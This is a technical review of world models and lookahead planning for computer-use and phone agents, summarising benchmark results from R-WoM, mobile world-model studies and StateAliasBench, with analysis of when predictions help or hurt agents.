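Mei and colleagues collected more than 30,000 passages from wikiHow and the official help pages of programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and Chrome. At the start of a task, a language model rewrites the user's request as a clearer search query. For example, "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about how to fork the ChatGPT repository in GitLab. The system finds passages with a similar meaning, and the language model reorders them by how useful they are for the task and keeps the top five.

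At each step, the policy proposes several actions. For each action, the world model uses the tutorials to predict the next several states in a single piece of reasoning, stopping early if further steps would add nothing. If the tutorials don't fit the current screen, it relies on its own knowledge. The language model then uses the tutorials to rank all the predicted sequences together, and the agent executes the action whose sequence ranks highest.

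In one desktop task, the agent had to copy an image from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. It lost track of the cursor and got stuck without a tutorial, but when given one, it used the program's Insert Image command, which kept the cursor in place.

Errors can still compound when the model writes the whole rollout at once, because the text for the third state depends on the text for the second.

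### What R-WoM gained

The table compares R-WoM with an agent without lookahead, an agent whose policy reads the tutorials but doesn't look ahead, and WebDreamer. The last column gives R-WoM's gain over the best of the other three, first in percentage points and then as a relative gain.

| Benchmark and model | No lookahead | Tutorials only | WebDreamer | R-WoM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% | 6.6 (21.5%) |
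| OSWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% | 2.5 (10.8%) |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% | 7.3 (23.4%) |
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.2% | 50.8% | 49.7% | 56.7% | 5.9 (11.6%) |
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.1% | 60.4% | 62.1% | 67.8% | 5.8 (9.3%) |
| WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 4.0 (16.3%) |
| WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% | 2.5 (8.0%) |
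| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% | 1.8 (5.6%) |

R-WoM did best in every row. Mei and colleagues report relative gains of 23.4% on OSWorld and 16.3% on WebArena, but the baseline scores were fairly low, and the OSWorld gain amounts to about six more completed tasks.

The OSWorld rows cover only the tasks for which the team could find a tutorial. The paper gives their number as 87 of 361 in one place and 85 in another. For tasks without a tutorial, the team generated about 1,300 short ones from 2,000 recordings in AgentNet, Wang and colleagues' collection of desktop demonstrations. None of the recordings showed a test task. R-WoM still came first, but its lead shrank to 2.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and 2.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this test covered all the remaining tasks, R-WoM's gain over WebDreamer with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be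 about 3.6 points across all of OSWorld. WebDreamer, which had no tutorials, did slightly worse than using no lookahead for two of the three models.

Tasks that change content, such as editing a document or a spreadsheet, made up 76% to 80% of R-WoM's failures on OSWorld and 63% to 65% on WebArena. In one such task, the agent had to work out employees' ages from their birthdays, and the search returned a passage about date and time formats. Mei and colleagues don't say what share of all the tasks change content, so the figures don't show that R-WoM fails at these tasks more often than at others. They also don't show how many failures left a damaged file. Still, a wrong prediction can do far more harm when the agent is editing a file than when it is looking something up.

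### The effect of a longer horizon

Mei and colleagues also tested horizons from one to four steps. WebDreamer improved a little at first, then levelled off and declined beyond two steps. R-WoM kept improving up to three steps and declined at four. Mei and colleagues attribute WebDreamer's decline to compounding errors and conclude that tutorials make longer rollouts more stable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tutorials, because R-WoM also ranks its rollouts instead of scoring them separately, though the tutorials may well be responsible for the difference.

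It also lacks a judge that reads the tutorials but sees no predictions. Nguyen and colleagues added one when they rebuilt R-WoM and tested it on 360 OSWorld tasks. The table shows success rates with a limit of 50 actions. Only the judge and the world model received tutorials in these runs, as in the original R-WoM.

| Language model | Judge with tutorials, no predictions | R-WoM, one step | R-WoM, two steps | R-WoM, three steps |
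|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.5% | 32.6% | 33.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.9% | 45.8% | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67.1% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 66.2% |

The judge did as well or better without predictions, and no horizon was consistently best. This suggests that R-WoM's original gains came largely from letting the judge read tutorials. But the result comes from a different model family and a new implementation, so it doesn't rule out that predictions help the Claude models.

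Predicting a second step can still help if the prediction is right. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by comparing predicted text with real screenshots, using Qwen3-VL-32B without tutorials.

| What the judge saw | 15 actions allowed: one step ahead | 15 actions allowed: two steps ahead | 50 actions allowed: one step ahead | 50 actions allowed: two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer's predictions | 41.4% | 40.1% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
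| R-WoM's predictions | 44.2% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Real screenshots | 44.7% | 48.0% | 46.8% | 50.6% |

Without information about future steps, the judge scored 43.8% and 47.4%. Adding one real screenshot hardly changed these scores, but adding two raised them by 4.2 and 3.2 points. The second predicted step helped much less than the second real one. Compounding errors would explain this, but the format might also have contributed, since the predictions were text and the real results were images. The differences are only a little larger than the variation between runs, so they are only suggestive.

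Most developers limit predictions to a few steps. According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier world models for software agents predicted one step ahead and rarely two. *MobileDreamer* (2026), for example, describes a phone agent that considers two actions at each step and predicts two steps ahead.

### Looking ahead only when it seems useful

A long rollout at every step also uses many input tokens. The next table shows total input tokens and success rates on OSWorld with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

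| Method | Input tokens | Compared with no lookahead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 29.4 million | 1.0 times | 59.1% |
| Tutorials only | 31.1 million | 1.1 times | 60.4% |
| WebDreamer | 204.7 million | 7.0 times | 62.1% |
| R-WoM | 69.0 million | 2.3 times | 67.8% |
| R-WoM, adaptive version | 31.9 million | 1.1 times | 66.4% |

WebDreamer uses so much input because it alternates between calls to the policy and the world model, and each call processes the context again. R-WoM needs one call per rollout. Finding the tutorials takes about five seconds per task, while the whole task takes roughly seven to sixteen minutes.

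The adaptive version uses the world model only when there seems to be a meaningful choice between actions. The policy normally proposes one action, and more only if the agent is stuck or an earlier action has failed. A second check skips the rollouts if the proposals are practically the same, such as two clicks a few pixels apart on one button. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these two rules cut the use of the world model by 84%, while the agent kept about five-sixths of R-WoM's gain over no lookahead. The agent still produced 36% more output tokens than without lookahead, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

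This trade-off is good for ordinary tasks, but the rule for when to look ahead doesn't suit irreversible actions. An agent about to overwrite last year's budget isn't stuck, and Ctrl+S seems the obvious next step, so it would propose only that, skip the rollout and lose the file.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, let the agent choose its horizon at every step, from zero up to a fixed maximum. In the simpler version, a language model reads the current state and picks a number. The other version trains a small predictor to pick it, using examples in which an expert's action is known. For each example, the researchers find the horizon that maximises

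log π(a* ∣ s, τ̂ₖ) − λk,

where a* is the expert's action, s is the current state, τ̂ₖ is a rollout of k steps, and λ is a charge for each imagined step. A longer horizon is worthwhile only if it makes the policy sufficiently more likely to choose the expert's action. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy and the predictor together, with a similar charge.

On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the imagined states became less accurate the further ahead the agent looked, and success with a fixed horizon peaked at three steps. Choosing the horizon at each step worked better than using a random horizon or any fixed horizon the researchers tried. The trained version completed 88.6% of the 140 test tasks and used about a fifth of the extra tokens needed to always look five steps ahead. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because agents that used a similar amount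 to compare actions without a world model completed at most 78.1%.

Even so, half of the trained agent's decisions took more than 14 seconds, most of it spent imagining future steps. Liu and colleagues tested only text environments, including a simplified shopping site, where a state is a short description and much easier to predict than an Excel window. Their formula also shares a weakness with R-WoM's adaptive version: it sets the best horizon to zero when the policy already favours the expert's action. In most recordings the expert pressed Ctrl+S, so the agent could learn to save without looking ahead. A safer rule would require lookahead before any action that could change or delete saved data, however confident the agent is.

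## When does a world model help an agent, and when does it make it worse?

A world model can help an agent reject bad actions, but a wrong prediction can make the agent reject a good one. The systems described so far have both helped and hurt agents. R-WoM raised success even with the strong Claude Sonnet 4.5, while two of four agents did worse with CUWM's text and image predictions together than with no prediction. These systems differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to explain why. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* makes a cleaner comparison by training four forms of world model on the same phone data and testing them with weak and strong agents. It used only Android, so its results may not carry over to desktop software.

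### Four world models trained on the same data

The four forms, as in the column H example, are text about the change, text about the whole next screen, code, and a generated image. Here, a diffusion model generates the images by refining random noise step by step. The team began with about 263,000 recorded screen changes from public datasets and kept about 80,000 after removing duplicates and faulty examples. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the descriptions and code that the world models learned from.

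Training made the text predictions more faithful. A judge model scored them for accuracy, completeness and relevance, out of a total of 15. Scores for descriptions of the change rose from 9.3 to 12.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model, while scores for descriptions of the whole screen rose from 6.0 to only 8.1.

On a separate test for images, the code-based model scored 85.4 out of 100 and the diffusion model scored 62.6. The gap was much wider for detail than for general appearance. The code-based images scored 87 and the diffusion images 82 on one measure of overall visual similarity, but 79 and 32 on whether buttons and text were in the right places.

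### Choosing a single action

The team first tested the predictions on single steps from recorded tasks. Each agent proposed three actions, and the system chose one based on their predicted results. The choice counted as correct if it matched the recorded action. The last column shows how often at least one of the three proposals was correct, which is the highest score any choice among them could reach.

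| Agent | No prediction | Text, change only | Text, whole screen | Code | Diffusion image | Correct action among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 62.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.8% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 71.6% | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | 69.5% | 72.2% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 75.2% |

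The Qwen agents gained at most one percentage point, and perfect choices would have gained them only two or three. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from code, out of a possible 4.8. The diffusion images lowered the accuracy of every openly available agent in the study, including two that the table leaves out. The images were also impractically slow to generate, at about a minute and a half per prediction.

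Gemini's result with code looks too good because it equals the upper limit to two decimal places on all three groups of tasks, which would mean the system never missed a correct candidate. Gemini also gained far less from code when it had to complete whole tasks, so the 25-point improvement is best treated with caution.

Text predictions caused a different problem for Gemini. The judge tended to score waiting highly, and with change descriptions, the share of steps with the right type of action fell from 77.2% to 64.2%. Overall accuracy still rose, mainly because the judge corrected click positions.

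### Completing whole tasks

The next test used live tasks on AndroidWorld, where a wrong choice affects every later step. Gemini 3 Flash scored the candidates for all the agents. The first four rows use M3A, a simple agent program, and the last uses Mobile-Agent-v3.5, which adds planning and reflection.

| Agent | No prediction | Text, change only | Text, whole screen | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
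| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 63.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 51.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 gained the most, so world models didn't simply make up for weak agents. Every form of prediction lowered Mobile-Agent-v3.5's success rate. On hard tasks, its success rate fell from 24.6% to 15.8% with either form of text prediction.

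The paper gives no error bars. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so each is worth about 0.9 percentage points, and many of the differences for Qwen amount to five tasks or fewer. Chance could explain those differences, but it is unlikely to explain Gemini's gain of 16 or 17 points.

Predictions written as code had looked best on single steps, but text predictions worked better on AndroidWorld. Its apps were new to the world models, and a code-based model has to write a whole page to predict even a small change. When the agent was renaming an audio file in one task, the predicted screens showed the old and new names run together. A page of code averaged about 5,400 tokens, compared with 122 for a description of the change. GPT-5.4 took 4.6 times as long per task with change descriptions as it did without predictions, and 14 times as long with code.

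It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the predictions. The live tests didn't include a version in which Gemini scored the candidates without predictions, and Nguyen and colleagues found on OSWorld that a judge with tutorials did about as well without seeing predictions as with them. From the judge's explanations, the team that ran the live tests concluded that Gemini often predicted an action's effect more accurately than the world model did. If so, much of Gemini's gain as an agent may have come from reconsidering its own proposals.

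### When all the candidates are the same

A judge can only help if the candidate actions differ. In one example from *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Qwen3-VL-8B proposed three actions for choosing a colour. Its explanations mentioned the first, second and third colours, but all three actions clicked the same element.

If an agent picks its most likely action with probability q, three independent samples will all be that action with probability q³, which is 73% when q is 0.9. The team measured how concentrated a model's choices were using entropy, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and rises as it spreads its probability over more answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's entropy averaged 0.15 and 0.08 on two sets of phone tasks, compared with 0.34 on a test of calling programming interfaces. In the single-step tests, the world model was used for 45% of the actions sampled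 from Qwen3-VL-8B, 85% of those from GPT-5.4 and 90% of those from Gemini.

Such confidence would be harmless if it were justified, but on one of the phone datasets, the most confident tenth of Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions were right only 65% of the time. The least confident tenth were right 42% of the time, so the model's confidence only weakly predicts whether it is right.

Showing the agent a prediction and asking it to think again didn't solve the problem. With descriptions of the whole screen, its correction rate was only 14.7%. It did better when it reconsidered only its uncertain decisions, reaching 61.3% accuracy, compared with 56.5% when Qwen chose among sampled actions using the same form of prediction.

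The largest improvement came from predicting the result of using every element on the screen before the agent proposed anything. Using code, this method raised accuracy to 70.4%. Nine sampled actions included a correct one only 66.0% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among them would have done worse. In the budget example, this method would let the agent consider the Save As command if it were on the screen, even if the agent would not have thought of it otherwise.

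Making these predictions takes a lot of computation because the phone screens had an average of 35 elements. An Excel window has many more, and a list of visible elements wouldn't include keyboard shortcuts such as F12. A desktop version would probably need a way to decide which predictions are worth making.

### When a wrong prediction spoils a good action

Another AndroidWorld example shows how a judge can reject the right action. An "Open with" window had appeared in front of a file manager, and two of the agent's three candidate actions were the same click to close it. For one, the world model predicted that the window would stay open, and the judge scored the click −0.8. For the other, it predicted that the window would close, and the judge scored the click 0.9.

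In another task, the agent had to press a button several times. The world model wrongly predicted that pressing it again would change nothing, so the judge concluded that the agent was stuck in a loop and penalised a correct action.

Whether lookahead helps on balance depends on how often it repairs a wrong action and how often it spoils a right one. As a simple model, the change in accuracy per step is

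G = (1 − a) × c × f − a × d.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The chance that the agent's own choice is right |
| c | If it is wrong, the chance that another candidate is right |
| f | The chance that the judge then picks a right candidate |
| d | If the agent's choice is right, the chance that the judge replaces it with a wrong one |

Take invented values of 0.5 for c, 0.6 for f and 0.05 for d. An agent that is right 60% of the time gains 9 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time loses 1.5, because it has few mistakes to repair and many good actions to spoil. If the weaker agent's candidates are nearly all the same and c falls to 0.1, it loses 0.6 points instead of gaining 9. Neither a weak nor a strong agent is therefore certain to benefit.

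This may explain the most puzzling rows in the AndroidWorld table. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B with Mobile-Agent-v3.5 completed almost the same share of tasks without predictions, yet change descriptions raised GPT-5.4's success rate by about eight points and lowered the other agent's by two. GPT-5.4's candidates probably differed more, so its judge had more chances to find a better one. The study doesn't measure c, f and d separately, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

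### Why a better picture can lead to a worse decision

Most fidelity measures cover the whole screen, but an agent usually needs only a small part of it, and that part changes with the task. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a predicted state leads an agent to the same decision as the real one.

The experiments use text environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. One test damaged descriptions of states in two ways. The first version removed irrelevant content, such as products the user didn't want. The second removed the target itself, so the recorded next action no longer made sense. A useful measure should give the second version a lower score.

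| Measure | Irrelevant content missing | Target missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| BERTScore, which compares meaning | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Behaviour consistency | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The first three measures preferred the page without the target, because most of its text was still there. Behaviour consistency instead uses a fixed reference agent and the action that came next in the recording:

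R = −| ℓ(a* ∣ h, ô) − ℓ(a* ∣ h, o) |

Here a* is the recorded next action, h is the history, and o and ô are the real and predicted pages. ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the reference agent assigns to that action, averaged over the action's tokens. R is zero if the agent assigns the action the same probability on both pages. If a one-token action has a probability of 0.8 on the real page and 0.2 on the predicted one, R is about −1.39. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same penalty, which discourages predictions that make a task look too easy.

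Huang and colleagues used this reward to retrain a world model that had learned by imitation. On WebShop, the share of pages it predicted exactly hardly changed, from 79.1% to 79.2%. The team also let agents complete tasks inside the world model and replayed their actions in the real shop. Of the tasks that Qwen3-8B could complete in the real shop, the share that succeeded in this replay rose from 34.5% before retraining to 48.3% after it. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 76% to 84%.

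A world model that gets nearly four in five pages exactly right can still mislead an agent over a whole task. The improvement from retraining is less certain than it looks in percentages. Qwen3-8B could complete only 29 of the 200 tasks in the real shop, so its gain amounts to four tasks, and the team trained each version only once.

For lookahead, the agent considered five actions at each step in WebShop.

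| Agent | No lookahead | Original world model | After behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 26.0% | 26.5% |

Lookahead itself produced most of the gain. Behaviour training added three completed tasks for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o. These increases are encouraging but too small to show that the new reward improves planning.

The reward also doesn't penalize a prediction error that wouldn't change the reference agent's next action. Suppose an agent saves over last year's budget and then closes the workbook. It would have been just as likely to close the workbook after saving a separate copy, so a prediction that misses the overwrite could get a perfect score. For irreversible actions, a world model probably needs an additional reward for predicting what happens to the user's data.

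### Training on imagined phone screens

Simplified screens can be good enough for learning a plan but poor for learning where to click. In a training experiment from *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Qwen3-VL-8B attempted tasks inside a code-based world model, starting from real screenshots and instructions from the AndroidControl dataset. GPT-5.4 filtered the attempts, and the agent then trained on those that remained.

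The agent's accuracy on recorded AndroidControl steps fell from 40.2% to 28.7%, and its accuracy on clicks fell from 39.4% to 20.7%. Many of its clicks now landed near the middle of the screen. The world model tended to leave out elements and centre the rest. On a stopwatch screen, for example, it left out the Lap button at the left edge and moved the remaining controls towards the centre.

Yet on live AndroidWorld tasks, the same kind of training raised success from 40.1% to 45.0%. The team suggests that the agent learned to plan better. Its poor aim may also have mattered little because the AndroidWorld instructions let an agent choose an element by its number in a list instead of giving a position. A desktop agent that works only from screenshots has no such list, so poor aim would probably reduce its success more.

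The improvement amounts to fewer than six tasks, and longer training reduced success to 41.6%. All the practice came from one batch of attempts by the original agent, so the later training may have fitted that agent's behavior too closely.

### Letting the agent decide when to simulate

An agent could avoid some bad predictions by requesting a prediction only when it needs one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine vision-language models decided when to request one. The agents had to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, navigate indoor scenes, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. None of the tasks involved software.

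For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try an action in the copy, see the result, and then decide what to do in the real environment. Any failure therefore came from how the agent used the simulator or from the rules of the test, not from bad predictions. The table shows results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Attempts with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Simulator optional | Simulation required |
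|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

When the simulator was optional, two of the nine models improved slightly, one stayed the same and six got worse. When the instructions required a simulation before each action, all nine did worse than without a simulator.

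The last column partly reflects the rules of the test. Each attempt was limited to 15 turns, and a simulation used a turn, just as a real move did. When simulation was required, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 14 turns per attempt and spent 12 of them in the simulator. This left it little chance to finish, even though it could make several moves in a turn. On a desktop, simulation would take time and money but wouldn't normally count toward an agent's action limit.

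Qian and colleagues also compared each attempt with and without access to the simulator. On the indoor navigation tasks, access turned 9.3% of GPT-5's attempts from failure to success and 12.3% from success to failure. For Llama-4-Maverick, the figures were 9.3% and 20.7%.

Simulation can't explain all of these figures. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only one of 300 navigation attempts, yet 31% of its results changed, about half for the better and half for the worse. The longer instructions or ordinary variation between runs must have caused nearly all of those changes. The overall drop in success is still a reason for caution, but the counts of attempts that the simulator "helped" or "hurt" are poor evidence about individual predictions.

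Agents that made more calls to the simulator succeeded less often. This may be because they kept simulating without settling on a plan, a common pattern when GPT-4o sorted the failures by cause. Harder tasks would produce the same correlation, since an agent that is struggling with a task has more reason to call the simulator.

### Checking a single guess

The study also included multiple-choice questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. The models seldom used it on these questions, and GPT-5 never did. When the simulator was optional, average accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point for any model.

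When simulation did help with these questions, the model had often used it to confirm a guess. Using simulation this way could also reinforce a wrong guess. For example, a model that wrongly places an object on the left may prompt the generator for a video of somebody reaching for it there. The generator produces a convincing video, which increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

A convincing video is weak evidence that the model's guess is right, because the generator would probably produce a similar one if the guess were wrong. Suppose the model is 60% sure of its guess, and the generator produces a convincing video 95% of the time when the guess is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. After seeing a convincing video, the model should be 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.36) ≈ 61% sure. If it treats the video as proof, almost all of the confidence it gains is unjustified.

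Qian and colleagues suggest that the agent simulate several explanations and compare each with what it can observe. For the budget workbook, it could predict the full file path if the workbook were the original and if it were a copy. It could then open the file's properties, which is harmless, to see which prediction was right. This is safer than asking the world model for a picture of a successful save.

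### Does lookahead prevent irreversible errors?

No published study seems to measure whether lookahead prevents irreversible errors, as distinct from raising success rates. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* mentions avoiding such errors as a reason for building world models, but its experiments measure accuracy and completed tasks.

The frozen lake comes closest, because falling into a hole ends the attempt. With the optional simulator, GPT-5's success there rose from 77% to 89%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 61% to 45%. But the results don't separate falls from attempts that ran out of turns. GPT-5's improvement also comes from only 64 attempts, of which 12 changed from failure to success and 4 from success to failure.

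Success rates can't replace the missing measurement because they don't count damage. Lookahead could raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 56% but also raise the share of tasks in which the agent destroys a file from 2% to 3%. Many users would then prefer the agent without lookahead. Lookahead could also raise the success rate without checking the dangerous actions. For example, R-WoM's adaptive version might do so and leave Ctrl+S unchecked in the budget example.

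A direct test would need many attempts because serious errors are fairly rare. If an agent caused lasting damage in 2% of tasks without lookahead and 1% with it, researchers would need about 2,300 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so one run without lookahead would produce only about seven such errors.

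Researchers could reduce that number by building tasks with a trap, such as a workbook whose full name is hidden and a Save command that would overwrite the original. They could run the tasks in virtual machines and then check the files against a list of permitted changes. The test should also include versions in which saving is safe, because an agent that never pressed Ctrl+S would avoid every overwrite but be of little use.

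## What can a world model not learn from the screen?

Suppose two computers show the same empty Notepad window, but one has an invoice number on its clipboard and the other has a home address. If an agent presses Ctrl+V on both, the invoice number appears in one window and the address in the other. A world model that receives only the screenshot and the action gets the same input both times, so it has no basis for predicting different results.

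*The GUI Is Not the State* calls this problem state aliasing, where two histories end in the same observation but the same action then leads to different results. Reinforcement learning researchers described it in the early 1990s as perceptual aliasing. The budget workbook with the hidden file name is another example.

A larger model with the same input still can't determine what text will be pasted, because that input contains no information about what is on this particular clipboard. The larger model may learn that people paste addresses more often than invoice numbers, and it may draw the pasted text more neatly.

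### How much information is missing?

Log loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to what happened, so it is 0 bits if that probability was 1 and 1 bit if it was one half.

Let P_A and P_B be the true probabilities of the next screen after the two histories, π_A and π_B the shares of cases in which each history occurs, and q the one prediction that the model has to use for both. The smallest average loss that the shared prediction adds is

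min_q [ π_A D(P_A ‖ q) + π_B D(P_B ‖ q) ] = JS(P_A, P_B).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the results follow P_A or P_B. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is above zero whenever P_A and P_B differ. The best q is the weighted average of P_A and P_B.

If the two clipboard contents are equally common, the best single prediction for both cases gives each result a probability of one half. The loss is then −log₂(½) = 1 bit every time, while a model that also received the clipboard's contents could reach zero. A deterministic model gives the same answer to the same input, so it gets at most one of the two cases right. A model that picks its answer at random each time gets both right at most a quarter of the time.

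If one history accounts for 90% of cases, the unavoidable loss falls to 0.47 bits, and a deterministic model can be right 90% of the time. But that model is wrong in all the rarer cases, which may be the ones where Ctrl+S destroys a file.

Averaged over all situations, the missing information is

H(oₜ₊₁ ∣ oₜ, aₜ) − H(oₜ₊₁ ∣ hₜ, aₜ),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next screen for a model that receives the current screen and the action, and the second is the uncertainty for a model that receives the whole history and the action. *The GUI Is Not the State* shows that a world model's loss, beyond that of a perfect predictor with the whole history, is the sum of this missing information and the model's own error. More training or a larger model can reduce only the model's own error.

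Lookahead planning can still use an uncertain prediction, as in the budget example, but a world model that generates a single image of the next screen doesn't show that the prediction is uncertain.

### Matched pairs in real Android apps

StateAliasBench, the benchmark in the same paper, tests this with 800 pairs of histories recorded in real Android apps. The two histories in a pair end on the same screen but in different hidden states, and the same next action has a different result in each. The pairs come from 25 templates, with 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state.

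| Hidden state | Templates | Example of two histories | Next action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored objects | 9 | The user confirms moving a file, or cancels | Search for the file | The file appears, or there are no matches |
| Clipboard | 5 | The user copies one text or another | Paste | Different text appears |
| Ordered collections | 5 | The user queues the same songs in two orders | Open the queue | The songs appear in different orders |
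| Timers | 6 | The user starts the same timer earlier or later | Wait, then open the notifications | The timer has gone off, or is still running |

The researchers checked that each world model's complete input was identical within each of the 800 pairs. They also replayed one pair from every template three times, and the results never changed. The different results within a pair therefore come from the hidden state, not from random variation in the apps.

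The test used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Code2World and gWorld, the two phone world models that write code, without retraining them. A pair counts as correct only if the model predicts the right result after both histories. Each cell gives Code2World's score first and gWorld's second.

| Input besides the current screen and action | Stored objects | Clipboard | Ordered collections | Timers |
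|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Raw history | 2% / 14% | 51% / 46% | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% |
| State recovered from the history | 80% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 71.5% / 68% | 81% / 86.5% |
| True state | 85% / 93% | 100% / 98% | 84% / 84.5% | 95% / 100% |

The zeros in the first row follow from the design, because a model that gives one answer to one input can't get both halves of a pair right. The raw history contains enough evidence for a separate model to recover the state, but the world models mostly failed to use it. On stored objects, adding the history lowered Code2World's accuracy on single predictions from 29% to 12%. Both world models had learned to predict from one screen at a time, so long histories were probably unfamiliar input. A world model trained on histories might do much better.

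### Recovering the state from the history

The recovery model is a small language model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2,538 recorded histories. It reads the earlier screens and actions and writes a short record. For a clipboard, the record contains the copied text, and for a timer, it shows whether the timer is running and how many seconds remain. The record was exactly right for 88.6% of the histories, and writing it took about 0.8 seconds on average.

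Before the world model receives this record, hand-written rules combine it with the next action to determine the result. For example, if the timer has 300 seconds left and the agent waits 360, the rules determine that the timer has gone off and produce an instruction for the world model to draw a notification with the words "Time's up" and a Stop button.

Another test shows how much these rules matter. It used versions of the recovery model that each specialised in one kind of state, and it added the help in stages.

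| What the world model received | Stored objects | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| The recovered record | 1% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |
| The record and the result of the action | 4% / 14.5% | 0% / 0% |
| The same, with a description of the screen layout | 26% / 40.5% | 0.5% / 22.5% |
| A full request rewritten around the result | 78.5% / 85.5% | 84% / 88.5% |

The recovered record by itself was no more useful than the raw history. The same rules had also been applied to the true state in the earlier table. The high scores therefore show that the history contains the hidden state and that the world models can draw a result when the instructions spell it out, but not that the models can work out that result from the hidden state themselves.

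The rules also make recovery errors harder to correct, because the world model treats the result as correct. When the researchers compared two recovery models, both made a mistake on the same 73 pairs, and Code2World got none of them right.

### A small gain for agents

The researchers then gave Code2World the recovered state while it helped two agents choose actions on AndroidWorld. Only the world model received this state, so any benefit had to come through its predictions.

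| Agent | Alone | With Code2World | With Code2World and the recovered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 44.8% | 47.4% |

The paper presents the last step as an additional gain of 66% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for Qwen3-VL-8B, relative to what the world model alone had added. Out of 116 tasks, GPT-5.4 completed two more and Qwen3-VL-8B three more. Qwen3-VL-8B also lost no task it had completed before. But even if the recovered state made no difference, three changed results would all be improvements by chance one time in eight.

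All three of those tasks involved files, so the gain at least appeared where the method should help. In one, the agent had to delete an audio file. Without the recovered state, the world model predicted a file with a similar name, and the agent kept scrolling until it ran out of steps. With the state, the agent searched for the exact name, found the file and deleted it.

The method covers only the four kinds of state that the researchers defined, each with its own record format and rules. On apps different from those in its training, the recovery model got about 80% of the records right, but only 72% of timer records. Excel has many more kinds of hidden state, such as the undo list, filtered rows and links to other workbooks, and writing rules for all of them would come close to rebuilding Excel.

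### Does the simulated phone stay the same phone?

Hidden state causes further trouble when an agent practices in a world model for many steps. If the user bookmarks an article and leaves the app, the next screen may not show the bookmark, but the world model still has to show it when the user comes back.

*GUI-CC* tests whether predicted screens stay consistent in this way. It counts a rollout as consistent if one possible sequence of phone states could have produced all its screens and allowed all its actions. This is a weaker requirement than correctness, because a model can paste text it made up and still be consistent if it keeps that text for the rest of the rollout.

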